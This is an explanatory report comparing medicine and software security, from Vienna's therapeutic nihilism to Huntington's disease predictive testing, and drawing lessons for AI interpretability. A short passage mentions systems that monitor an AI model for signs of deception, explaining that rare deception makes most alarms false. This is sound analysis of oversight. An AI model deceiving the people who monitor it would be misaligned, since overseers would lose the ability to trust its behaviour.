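# When diagnosis outpaces treatment: precedents from medicine and software security, and what they mean for AI

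## What does it mean for diagnosis to run ahead of treatment?

Diagnosis runs ahead of treatment when people can tell that something is wrong with a body or a machine before they can fix it. Doctors have been in this position for about two centuries, and software security teams for some decades. Researchers who study the internals of AI models now ask whether they are in it too. In this report, detection means establishing that a fault or disease is present, whether or not anyone can do anything about it. A remedy removes the fault or stops the disease.

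### Vienna in the mid-nineteenth century

An early, well-recorded case is the medical school at the General Hospital in Vienna, which once drew students from all over Europe. Its doctors had become very good at telling what was wrong with a patient but had few treatments that worked.

The accuracy came from combining two kinds of work. Joseph Skoda examined living patients by percussion (tapping the chest and judging the sound) and auscultation (listening to the chest, usually through a stethoscope), and in 1839 he published a simplified classification of the sounds. Carl von Rokitansky, a pathologist, oversaw autopsies. A doctor could therefore compare what he had heard in a patient's chest with what the lungs looked like after death, and correct himself before the next patient. Hektoen International (2026) credits Rokitansky with more than 30,000 autopsies, although *Foreign Correspondence*,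 a visitor's account, reports that his assistants did all of them, at 1,500 to 2,000 a year. Rokitansky never practised medicine. Skoda did, and his contemporaries laughed at him. According to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*, one professor joked that he had never heard a pneumonia play the fiddle.

The treatments these men had inherited included bloodletting, tartar emetic (an antimony compound that makes people vomit), calomel (a mercury compound) and many herbs. As they learned more about disease, they believed less in all of these treatments. This led to therapeutic nihilism, the view that doctors could cure few diseases or none with the means they had, and did better to leave most patients alone. In Skoda's version, a doctor could diagnose, define and comprehend a disease but had no means to cure it. This account of Skoda's view comes from the New York physician Abraham Jacobi,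 who qualified around 1851 and later attacked the doctrine, in an essay on "expectant treatment" (watching and waiting) reprinted in *Selections and Abstracts* (1905).

Józef Dietl, a senior physician at another Vienna hospital, wrote the manifesto. His *Praktyczne obserwacje na podstawie wyników badań w Szpitalu Okręgowym w Wiedniu* (2013) is a Polish translation of the book, first published in the mid-nineteenth century. In the preface, he responds to a complaint he heard every day from laymen and doctors alike, that there is no use in finding a defective heart valve with a stethoscope when nobody can mend it. Dietl partly agreed. He thought doctors knew far more than they had a few decades earlier but could do less, because the new knowledge had shown one treatment after another to be useless. But he did not accept that this made the knowledge useless. He argued that people should judge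 a doctor by what he knows rather than by how many patients he cures, and that "our strength" lay in knowledge, not action.

Dietl's examples are better than the slogan, which sounds like an excuse. They show how a diagnosis could spare a patient harmful treatment even when it did not lead to a cure. A doctor who recognised tuberculosis could not cure it, but he knew that it often subsided on its own, so he did not weaken the patient with regular small bleedings or a diet of snail and nettle soup. A doctor who had heard a faulty heart valve would not mistake the patient's tight chest and bloody phlegm for pneumonia and bleed him heavily for it.

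Dietl also counted deaths. An 1852 editorial, *Treatment of Pneumonitis, Etc*, gives his first figures for pneumonia, in which bled patients died at nearly three times the rate of patients left to recover unaided. A later series of 750 patients, summarised in *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1853), came from a hospital where doctors had bled nobody for pneumonia since 1844. The editor of the *Western Lancet* immediately raised the obvious objection that the groups might have differed in age and nutrition, and nobody could tell whether they had. Wunderlich, in *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857), reported figures from his Leipzig clinic that favoured bleeding.

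| Series | Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietl, first figures | Bloodletting | 85 | 17 | 20% |
| Dietl, first figures | Tartar emetic, no bloodletting | 106 | 22 | 21% |
| Dietl, first figures | Expectant | 189 | 14 | 7% |
| Dietl, 1847–50 | Expectant | 750 | 69 | 9% |
| Wunderlich | Bloodletting | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Wunderlich | No loss of blood at all | 76 | 13 | 17% |

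Wunderlich left out patients who arrived dying, and he noted that doctors had generally not bled them. This suggests that his clinic bled the stronger patients, which would make bloodletting look better than it was. Neither man assigned patients to treatments at random, so we can't tell from either set of figures how much harm or good bleeding did. But in Dietl's larger series, about nine in ten patients recovered without bloodletting, so most of them cannot have needed it. Doctors later gave up bloodletting for pneumonia altogether.

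Dietl admitted that leaving patients alone made the illness harder to bear. Of the 750, 515 were severely short of breath. Bleeding would have eased that for a while, and without it the struggle to breathe was almost intolerable. He thought the quicker convalescence more than made up for this.

Other critics thought that the school had stopped caring about patients. In *Some Medical Observations in Europe*, an American visitor complained that hospital doctors there saw relieving symptoms as an obstacle to diagnosis, and would not treat a fever just to lower it, because the temperature might be a clue. *The First Paragraph of the Organon*, an 1892 letter in a homeopathic journal, reports a friend's impression that Vienna physicians seemed disappointed when they could not confirm a diagnosis by autopsy. This is hearsay, and the journal's readers favoured a rival system of medicine.

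Jacobi's criticism deserves more weight because he conceded what the nihilists had got right. He agreed that the old drug mixtures did constant harm and that doctors had known little about which medicines were reliable. But he argued that the attitude had outlasted the reasons for it. Even within the Vienna circle, Hebra showed daily that local treatment could cure diseases that others had given up on. Pharmacology and systematic experiment then supplied more remedies, but doctors still waited, out of what Jacobi called "modesty, ignorance and laziness". He also described two of his own mistakes. When a young man came to him with pain and swelling above the liver, Jacobi waited for an abscess to come to the surface, and it burst into the chest cavity and killed the man. A woman and her child died during her first labour because he persisted with forceps when he should have operated.

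The editor who reprinted the essay answered, without giving figures, that for every patient lost by waiting, doctors probably harmed two or more by meddling. There is better evidence that the pessimism could become outdated. *Therapeutic nihilism?* (1996) disputes a standard pharmacology textbook's use of that label for the years 1908 to 1935. A survey of the treatments then available found 25 diseases that doctors could already cure, 15 of them infections.

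### Three different gaps

Mitigation, which falls between detection and remedy, is any action that limits the harm while the fault remains. Dietl's preface has examples of all three. Hearing the defective valve is detection. Sensible care that lengthens the patient's life without improving the valve is mitigation. Bloodletting for breathlessness was also a mitigation, though probably a bad one, since the relief was brief and the patient had lost the blood. Scabies had a remedy, because killing the mites ended the disease within days or even hours.

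"Diagnosis ahead of treatment" can describe three quite different situations, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Vienna's heart patients had no effective treatment for what their doctors had found. The standard modern example is Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. In the 1980s, laboratories began offering healthy people a predictive test for it, when doctors had nothing that would stop the disease.

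Repair capacity is scarce when people know how to fix each finding but findings arrive faster than they can fix them. This happens at companies with thousands of known but unfixed software flaws.

In the gap called unneeded treatment, a treatment exists and may work well, but many of the findings would never have caused harm, and treating them does. Cancer screening, for instance, finds some tumours that would never have troubled the patient, and operating on one of these brings the risks of surgery with no benefit.

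The distinction between these gaps matters most when somebody proposes a better test. If no remedy exists, more detection means that more people learn they have a disease that can't be treated, which some may want and others may not. If repair capacity is scarce, more detection makes the queue longer, unless the test also helps to show which cases are urgent. If treatment is unneeded, a more sensitive test can lead to people being harmed by treatment they would otherwise have avoided. Research into new remedies directly helps with the first gap but does little for the other two. A problem can also move from one gap to another. For example, when a new drug is developed but only a few clinics can give it, the problem changes from a missing remedy to scarce repair capacity.

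### How often a positive result is right

So far the findings have been correct ones. Many are not, and four terms are needed to say how many.

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it correctly marks as positive. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly marks as negative. The base rate is a property of the population tested, and is the share of those people who have the disease. A person who tests positive wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. That value depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate.

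Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 10 of them have the disease, a base rate of 1%. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 10 who are ill, 9 test positive. Of the 990 who are well, about 50 (5%) also test positive.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Negative result | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
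| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 59 positive results are correct, or about 15%. In general, where $p$ is the base rate,

$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

The healthy group is so much larger that even a small error rate produces more false positives than there are true cases. If 100 of 1,000 people were ill, the same test's positive predictive value would rise to about 67%. Making the test more sensitive hardly helps when the disease is rare. Even at 100% sensitivity, only 17% of the positives in the first group would be correct. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% instead would increase that figure to about 48%. Negative results are much more reliable, since only one of the 941 people the test cleared in the first group has the disease.

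The same arithmetic applies outside medicine, to a program that scans code for flaws or a system that monitors an AI model for signs of deception. If the flaws or deception are rare, most of the alarms may be false even if the detector is good, and somebody has to check every one.

### Flaws in software and faults in AI models

In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, such as a mistake in a login page that lets a stranger in without a password. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A programmer who understands the flaw can usually find the lines of code that cause it and rewrite them. But the patch protects only the computers it is installed on, so the owners of perhaps thousands of computers then have to install it. Until they do, they can mitigate the flaw, for example by switching off the faulty feature or blocking outside access to it.

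AI models have no such lines. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that no engineer writes by hand. A training process adjusts them until the model produces good answers. When the model processes text, each layer in a stack computes more numbers, which make up the model's internal activity. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the model, rather than of its output.

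One common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. A researcher runs the model on many examples with known answers, such as true and false statements, records the activity at some layer, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier then succeeds on new examples, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not be using it. Steering is an attempt to change the model's output by changing its internal activity while it runs, often by adding a fixed pattern of numbers. It is closer to mitigation than to remedy because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the model's original behavior returns when steering is switched off.

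A probe may therefore reveal a fault that nobody knows how to remove. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes such a case in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The model's answers had a sensitivity of 0.451, so it missed more than half of the cases it should have caught. Yet a pattern in its internal activity distinguished the cases it caught from those it missed. Given one of each, the pattern ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. Steering the model with that pattern closed only part of the gap. The situation resembles Dietl's, though one small model, already old by the end of 2026, is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

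*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact. It argues that the field lacks a standard of evaluation more than it lacks new methods, and proposes actionability, meaning how far an insight lets people make concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Dietl, who wanted doctors judged by their knowledge, would presumably have objected to that standard, but his best examples meet it. The doctor who heard a defective valve decided against bloodletting, although he had no cure. A developer who finds a fault that no known training will remove might likewise decide not to release the model, or not to use it for certain work.

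## How much is a finding worth when the remedy is weak or missing?

Decision theory values a finding by what it leads somebody to do differently, as Dietl did with the defective heart valve. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with a test result rather than making the best decision without it. Ronald Howard, an American engineer, set out the idea in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". By this measure, even a very accurate test is worth nothing if every possible result would lead to the same decision.

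So we need to know how likely a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm. That probability is the treatment threshold.

### Deriving the treatment threshold

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced the threshold in 1975. They imagined a doctor who does not know whether a patient has a disease, has no more tests to order, and must decide whether to treat. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient.

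| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
| Not treated | $U_3$ | $U_4$ |

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, go through the derivation. The net benefit of treating a sick person is $B=U_1-U_3$. The harm of treating a healthy one is $H=U_4-U_2$. If the patient has the disease with probability $p$, the expected utility of treating is $pU_1+(1-p)U_2$, and that of not treating is $pU_3+(1-p)U_4$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $pB-(1-p)H$. Treating is better when this is positive, which means when

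$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

The probability of disease above which treatment is worth giving depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If a treatment helps a sick person ten times as much as it harms a healthy one, this threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. If the benefit and harm are equal, it is 50%. As the benefit shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises towards 100%, and a treatment with no benefit is never worth giving.

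Doctors have not used the model much. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have usually looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They think this is partly because people apply the formula where it does not fit. For some conditions, such as a recurrent blood clot, the "disease" is the event the treatment is meant to prevent, so the formula counts it twice, in both the probability and the utilities. In such cases they treat the patient's predisposition as certain and favor treatment if the risk of the event is higher than the treatment's harm divided by the share of events it prevents. A drug that prevented 80% of clots but caused equally serious bleeding in 2% of patients would be worth taking only if the risk of a clot was above 2.5%.

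### One test and two treatments

The test from the background section gave 9 correct positives and about 50 false ones (49.5 on average) among 1,000 people with a base rate of 1%. We assume here that the test is free and harmless.

Suppose first that $B=10$ and $H=1$. Without the test, everybody has a 1% chance of being ill, which is far below the threshold of 9.1%, so the doctor treats nobody. With the test, people who test positive have a 15.4% chance of being ill, which is above the threshold, so the doctor treats them. The 9 who are ill gain 90 units in total and the healthy people who are treated lose 49.5, so the group gains about 40 units from the test.

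If the benefit is halved to $B=5$, the threshold rises to 16.7%, and the probability of disease after a positive result no longer reaches it. If the doctor treated everybody who tested positive, the sick would gain 45 units and the healthy would still lose 49.5. So the doctor should treat nobody, and the test is worth nothing because the doctor would have made the same decision without it.

| Benefit to a sick person ($B$) | Treatment threshold | Chance of disease after a positive result | Net effect of treating all positives, per 1,000 tested | Value of this test | Value of a perfect test |
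|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 15.4% | +40.5 | 40.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 15.4% | −4.5 | 0 | 50 |

The last column shows that the weaker treatment still benefits anyone known to be ill. In this population, however, the test becomes worthless once $B$ falls to 5.5, while the treatment still helps sick people until $B$ reaches zero. A test therefore has to be more accurate when the remedy is weak, and in particular it has to produce fewer false positives. With $B=5$, raising the sensitivity to 100% would make the test worth only half a unit per 1,000 people. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would make it worth about 35.

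A remedy can also be weak because it often fails, even if it works well when it succeeds. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's threshold to such treatments and calculates the minimum probability of success a treatment needs at a given probability of disease. In the paper's example, a drug worth 10 units when it works and nothing when it fails must work in more than 55% of sick patients for the test to be worth doing.

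The same test can be worthless in one group and useful in another. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two further thresholds, which bound the range of disease probabilities where testing makes sense. Below the lower threshold, even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to treat. Above the upper one, even a negative result would leave it likely enough to treat, so the doctor should treat without testing. With $B=5$ and a harmless test, the range runs from about 1.1% to 66%, so the 1% group falls just below it. In a group where 10% were ill, perhaps because its members already had symptoms, the test would gain about 405 units per 1,000 people.

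Patients also differ in how much they mind side effects. Someone who minds them twice as much as the average patient has an $H$ of 2 and a slightly smaller $B$, so her threshold is about 18% even for the better treatment. At that threshold, the test is worth nothing to her, though it benefits most people. For this reason, Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's own weighting of harms in the formula.

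### Decisions other than treatment

If there is no remedy, $B$ is zero and even a perfect test is worthless by this calculation. Dietl's critics applied the same calculation to the heart valve, but they left out the decision about bloodletting.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) makes the general point that the same information becomes more valuable when a person has a further decision to make. Suppose the people in the example could also put their affairs in order, which is worth 3 units to somebody who is ill and wastes 0.2 units of effort for somebody who is well. The threshold for planning is only about a 6% chance of illness, because planning takes so little effort. A positive result now changes what people do even with the weaker treatment, so the test is worth about 17 units per 1,000 people instead of nothing.

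A patient who cannot be cured can still make many such decisions. People who learn that they have an inherited disease may decide not to have children, or to have them sooner. They may retire early, or choose who will make decisions for them later. Someone who learns of an untreatable infection can avoid passing it on, which mostly benefits others. A patient with a diagnosis can also join a trial of an experimental drug. Each decision has its own benefits and drawbacks, and therefore its own threshold.

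The data's value for research is harder to include in the calculation. Like Rokitansky's autopsies, a register of people with a known disease may help later patients, because researchers can use it to study how the disease progresses and to test a treatment. A calculation that counts only benefits to the person tested sets this value at zero, which is clearly too low. But nobody can say in advance how much one more result will contribute to a future treatment, and the argument could justify almost any amount of testing. It is a better reason to invite volunteers than to test people who gain nothing themselves.

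Some people want information for its own sake. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, describes an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which one choice was best whatever the facts were, and participants still paid to learn the facts. It also describes a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi that asked people whether they would take various genetic tests. Between 33% and 47% said yes when no treatment was available, compared with between 80% and 93% when there was one. Treatment made people much more willing to be tested, but a large minority wanted the answer without it, whether for planning or out of curiosity.

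### Why free information should never hurt

In standard theory, a rational person has no reason to refuse a free test, even a poor one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a version of this in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the best-known proof is I. J. Good's, from 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a neglected forerunner, the Polish logician Hosiasson, who published closely related arguments in 1931.

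The proof is short. Let $f(j,k)$ be the expected utility of action $j$ in the case where the test gives result $k$, multiplied by the probability of that result. Somebody who sees the result first can pick the best action for each $k$. Somebody who decides without it must pick one action for all of them. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\geq\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

because picking the best item in every case cannot give a smaller total than picking the same item throughout. In plainer terms, a person who has seen the result can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the result, which is what happened to the test when $B=5$.

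Skyrms spells out the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that looking changes nothing else. He illustrates it with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Another is that the person knows they will draw the right conclusion from the result and then choose the best action. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst option.

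Other conditions are more technical. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail in strategic situations, where a person's actions change how likely states of the world are. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem also does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, such as a patient who can only say that the risk is between 1% and 20%.

### Why people refuse to look

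Golman and colleagues count someone as avoiding information only if they know it is available and either have free access to it or would decline it even if it were free. A patient who skips an expensive test may only be saving money, so the clearest evidence comes from people who pay not to know. Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two types of herpes virus, both incurable. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had type 1, and 16% did so for type 2, a sexually transmitted infection that most of them thought more serious.

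The obvious explanation is dread. In the models of Caplin and Leahy and of Kőszegi, which Golman and colleagues review, people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, so a positive result does harm before anyone acts on it. In the example with the better treatment, if each positive result caused 0.7 units of distress, less than the harm of one needless treatment, the distress would cancel the whole gain of 40 units. Most of that distress would fall on people who were not ill.

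This leaves out the relief of the 941 or so people who test negative. If dread rose in proportion to the chance of disease, their relief would cancel the added fear, because the average chance across the group is still 1%. Dread makes a test harmful on balance only if bad news hurts people more than equally good news helps them. Golman and colleagues think this assumption is almost too powerful, because it predicts far more avoidance than researchers find.

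Kőszegi's model predicts that people will be least willing to seek a diagnosis for the most serious conditions, and that nobody will avoid a test for a disease that doctors can reliably cure. Some behaviour fits the model. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or fading, though they have more to gain from going. Emily Oster and colleagues have similarly suggested that many people at risk of Huntington's disease forgo testing because they want to stay optimistic.

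People may also overestimate how bad the news will be. Smith and colleagues followed patients whose bowel had been partly rerouted through the abdomen. Over six months, patients whose operation was permanent grew happier, until they were about as happy as the general population, while those who might later have it reversed grew more miserable. The evidence is only indirect, because nobody in the study was avoiding a test, but it suggests that patients who stay uncertain to keep hoping may not end up happier.

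The theorem also assumes that people choose the best action once they have a result, but under pressure to act they do not always do so. With the weaker treatment, a patient who tests positive is better off untreated. If patients or doctors cannot bring themselves to forgo treatment, the test goes from having no value to leaving the group 4.5 units worse off per 1,000 people. People sometimes anticipate this pressure and avoid information because it would change what they do. Woolley and Risen asked participants to imagine being offered a slice of cake, and about 63% did not want to know how many calories were in it. The researchers told them anyway, and a high calorie count put people off the cake whether or not they had wanted to know.

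Other people may also act on a test result. An insurer might raise its prices or an employer might reject an applicant, so the test can change the patient's circumstances as well as their knowledge. The consequences can be far more serious. *The Right Not to Know* (Davies and Savulescu, 2020) cites a study of women whose HIV infection became known, some of whom were assaulted and some of whom killed themselves. Strict confidentiality and laws against discrimination can therefore make a test more valuable, even if neither the test nor the treatment improves.

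Finally, getting information usually takes effort. Somebody has to attend the appointment, read the result and understand it, which leaves less attention for other things. Golman and colleagues do not count it as avoidance when people ignore information to save effort, but the effort still matters when the stakes for each person are small. The better treatment's gain of 40 units is about 0.04 units for each person tested, so the test is not worth taking if the trouble of taking it is more than a twenty-fifth as bad as a needless treatment.

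### A right not to know

If knowing can do harm, it seems natural to let patients refuse the information. Documents from the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the World Medical Association all support a right not to know, which lets a patient require a doctor or researcher to withhold medical information about them. The usual defence is autonomy, a person's right to run their own life. *The Right to Know* summarises Roberto Andorno's version, in which a doctor who discloses unwanted results makes a decision that belongs to the patient. Unwanted disclosure also removes an option, because the patient cannot go back to not knowing.

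Several philosophers reply that this defence is incoherent. Rosamond Rhodes argues that a person who chooses to stay ignorant leaves their life to chance, and so cannot appeal to the right to direct it. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood give the example of someone who does not know that they have five years to live rather than twenty-five. Many of this person's priorities will be wrong, and some of their plans will be self-defeating.

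Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, answers that everybody makes plans without knowing when they will die, yet we do not usually say that their lives are not their own. She imagines a woman, Gina, who wants children and does not know that she is infertile. Gina's plan is less likely to succeed, but it is still hers. If she wanted children only because her neighbours expected it, without realising this, her ignorance would do more damage, because the plan would not really be hers. Bortolotti thinks that not knowing a genetic result is like not knowing about the infertility. She does not defend a right not to know that overrides everything else.

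Davies and Savulescu reach a similar conclusion by separating decisions that use medical information from decisions about whether to receive it. A man whose parent had Huntington's disease can learn what the disease involves and that his own risk is 50%, and then make a well-informed choice not to take the test. He will make some later decisions less well, but his choice to refuse was autonomous. This seems right, and it changes the question from whether ignorance destroys autonomy to how much a person loses by not knowing. That loss depends on what the person could have done with the result, which the value of information measures.

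*Incidental findings of uncertain significance* reports an objection from some writers that refusing to know about a genetic risk made sense for Huntington's disease, where doctors could do little, but makes no sense now that genetic tests can be of great benefit. The paper responds that this assumes what it needs to show, since doctors still can't do anything about many findings. Both sides can be right about different tests. The case for refusing weakens as the remedy improves, so it has to be judged separately for each disease.

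The right not to know also has limits in practice, because one person's result may reveal another's. Bortolotti describes a son who wants to be tested for Huntington's disease and a father, also at risk, who does not want to know. If the son has the gene, so does the father. Davies and Savulescu say the right binds doctors and researchers, not relatives, so the son would not violate it by telling his father. The father could therefore still learn his status against his wishes.

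Asking patients whether they want to know about a finding can itself reveal it. A doctor cannot ask about every possible disease, so a patient who is asked about one learns that the doctor suspects it. If the doctor says only that the results show something, the patient knows too little to make a real choice, and Davies and Savulescu would not count a refusal as even minimally informed. Their example of a good refusal works because people with a family history of Huntington's disease know their risk before any test, but few other diseases come with such a clear warning.

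## What did families do with a test for untreatable Huntington's disease?

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease have never taken the test that predicts whether they will develop it. Laboratories have offered a test since 1986 and a nearly perfect one since 1993, but no approved treatment slows the disease. Researchers have counted the people who took the test, asked others why they refused it, and followed both groups for years.

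### The disease and the two tests

Huntington's disease destroys nerve cells in the brain, causing involuntary movements, psychiatric problems and a slow loss of the ability to think. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Some drugs ease the symptoms, so they count as mitigations in the sense used here.

Huntington's disease comes from a fault in a single gene, huntingtin, in which the DNA letters CAG repeat too many times. One faulty copy is enough to cause the disease, so each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The number of repeats largely determines what happens to the carrier.

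| CAG repeats | What they mean for the carrier |
|---|---|
| Under 27 | No disease |
| 27–35 | No disease, but the repeat may lengthen in later generations |
| 36–39 | The disease may or may not appear |
| 40 or more | The disease will appear if the person lives long enough |

In 1983 James Gusella and colleagues found a genetic marker for the disease, a piece of DNA that varies between people and lies so close to the gene that parents usually pass on both together. Linkage testing based on this marker began in 1986. A laboratory compared blood from several family members to work out which version of the marker was inherited with the disease, then checked whether the person being tested had that version. The result was only a probability, because the marker and gene are occasionally inherited separately, and some families had too few living relatives to get a result.

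An international group found the gene itself in 1993. After that, a laboratory could count the repeats in one person's blood, with sensitivity and specificity close to 100%. False positives, which outnumbered true ones in the earlier example of a rare disease, seldom occur here. Carriers still don't know when their symptoms will start, because the number of repeats explains only 50–70% of the variation in age at onset.

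### The counselling protocol

Patients helped to write the rules for using the test. According to *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, the international Huntington's patients' association and a World Federation of Neurology research group formed a joint committee, which wrote recommendations for counselling before and after the test. They revised the recommendations after the gene was discovered and again in 2013.

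Someone who wants the test first meets a genetic counsellor, who explains the disease and the test and asks what they would do with either result. The Dutch programme required at least two such sessions before the test and one after it (Maat-Kievit, Vegter-van der Vlis and colleagues, *Paradox of a better test for Huntington's disease*). The international guidelines recommend at least a month between receiving the information and deciding. If the person goes ahead, a laboratory tests their blood. The counsellor gives them the result in person, preferably with a companion present, and more counselling should follow.

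Applicants can leave the testing process at any step, even after giving blood, and come back years later. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, a survey of affected families in Slovakia, stresses this freedom. It lets people exercise their right not to know. The same right explains the rule against testing healthy children, because a parent who had a child tested would take away a choice the child could have made at 18. The centre in Bochum, Germany, offers minors counselling without a test. British centres made a few exceptions, usually to plan a child's care, but under-18s account for only 68 of more than 9,000 tests there.

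### How many people took it

*22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) uses records from all 23 UK centres that offered the test. The centres carried out 9,407 predictive tests between 1993 and 2014, and the median age of applicants was 37. Among people who started with a 50% risk, 54.8% of results were negative and 44.9% positive. The split is uneven because the 50% risk applies at birth, and someone who reaches middle age without symptoms is a little less likely to be a carrier.

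To turn a count of tests into a rate of uptake, researchers need to know how many people could have taken one, and no country has a complete list. Baig and colleagues used a formula that Tassicker, Teltscher and colleagues (2009) had proposed in *Problems assessing uptake of Huntington disease predictive testing and a proposed solution*:

$$\text{uptake}=\frac{T}{P+N}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tests, $P$ the number of adults at 50% risk when the period begins, and $N$ the number who join them later. For $P$, Baig and colleagues assumed that 12.3 in every 100,000 adults have the disease and that there are 4.2 people at 50% risk for each patient. That gives roughly 5,500 patients and 23,000 people at risk in 1994. Patients live for an average of 18.8 years after symptoms begin, so about one in nineteen is a new case each year, which adds about 1,200 people at risk annually. By 2014 the total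 had reached about 48,000, of whom about 8,400, or 17.4%, had taken the test.

Most older estimates left out $N$. They divided all the tests ever done by the number of people at risk at a single moment, so uptake seemed to rise every year even if interest in testing had not. This method would give about 36% for the British figures. Tassicker and colleagues used it for the Australian state of Victoria and got 35%, far more than they could see in local family trees. The new formula lowered that figure to 15.4%.

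The British estimate is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how common the disease is. If prevalence is 8 per 100,000 adults, uptake was 26.8%. The denominator also includes people who had only just become eligible and may have taken the test since, so lifetime uptake could be higher. But under any plausible assumptions, the share tested by 2014 was well below half.

Fewer people took the test as it became familiar. British centres tested an average of 535 people at 50% risk a year from 1994 to 1998, and 362 a year from 1999 to 2014. The earlier figure may be higher partly because a backlog of people had been waiting for a direct test.

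The centres recorded reasons for testing for about half of the people they tested, and each person could give more than one. Of these people, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty, 57.7% to plan for the future, 38.3% to inform relatives and 23% to make decisions about having children. Only 9.6% mentioned hope of a future treatment. A test can help people plan and decide about having children even when there is no treatment. Reducing uncertainty, the most common reason, looks more like wanting to know for its own sake.

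*Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025), a review by European specialists, includes the account of a man who had known for some time that the disease was in his family but put off testing until he and his partner wanted children. The test showed that he had 40 repeats. The couple are now using IVF with genetic testing of the embryos.

### People who changed their minds, and people who declined

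Many people ask for the test and then do not take it. In *Prospective Evaluation of Predictive DNA Testing for Huntington's Disease*, Ibisler, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2017) followed people who came to the Bochum centre between 2010 and 2012. At first, 71% wanted the test, but fewer took it. At one Huntington centre, 333 of the 663 people who requested a test between 1993 and 2009 completed the protocol and received a result.

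This could mean that counselling helps people discover what they want, or that a slow procedure wears them down. The evidence slightly favours the first explanation. In Genoa, Mandich, Lamp and colleagues (2017) reviewed 299 people who applied between 1993 and 2014, and only two cited the complexity of the protocol. However, clinic records leave out people whom the procedure deterred from applying at all.

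Beginning in 1999, PHAROS, a North American study, enrolled 1,001 at-risk adults who had not taken the test and had no plans to. Investigators examined them about every nine months for early signs of the disease. They also analysed the participants' DNA, on the understanding that nobody would learn their own result. According to *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease*, 104 participants later took a test outside the study.

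Karen Anderson, a psychiatrist at Georgetown University, and colleagues asked 733 of the participants why they had declined testing. Pena reports in *Genetic Testing for Huntington's Declined Due to Lack of Effective Treatments* that 66% gave the lack of an effective treatment as a major reason, and the same share cited being unable to undo the knowledge. Most were not concerned about the length of the process (61%) or the burden of taking part (59%). Just over half (53%) expected that a therapy to delay the disease would arrive within ten years. They gave these answers between 1999 and 2008, and no such therapy arrived within that ten-year period.

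Anderson points out, in Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn*, that people who decline the test have fewer conversations with clinicians, because the counselling comes with it. This side effect of the protocol was almost certainly unintended. People who decline still live with the same family history and the same 50% risk.

### What the results did to people

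Before testing began, many doctors feared that bad results would lead to suicides. The first large follow-up, published by Sandi Wiggins and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992, was reassuring. It covered 135 people in Canada's linkage testing programme. The test raised the estimated risk for 37 of them and lowered it for 58. The other 40 learned nothing new, either because the test gave no clear answer or because they chose not to take it. All 135 filled in questionnaires on distress, depression and well-being before the test and at intervals over the following year.

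People who got good news became less distressed, and those who got bad news were, on average, no more distressed than before the test. After a year, the people with bad news were less depressed than those whose risk had not changed, which suggests that uncertainty would have been harder on them than the result was. But the participants had chosen to take the test, presumably because they thought they could cope, and they had counselling throughout. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the majority who refuse the test would have taken the same news.

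An average can also hide a few very bad outcomes. In 1999, Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues surveyed testing centres around the world to look for such outcomes among 4,527 people who had taken the test. They counted 5 suicides, 21 suicide attempts and 18 admissions to psychiatric hospital, which together affected about 1% of the group. All five people who died by suicide already had signs of the disease. Centres could report only the events they had heard about, so the true number may be higher.

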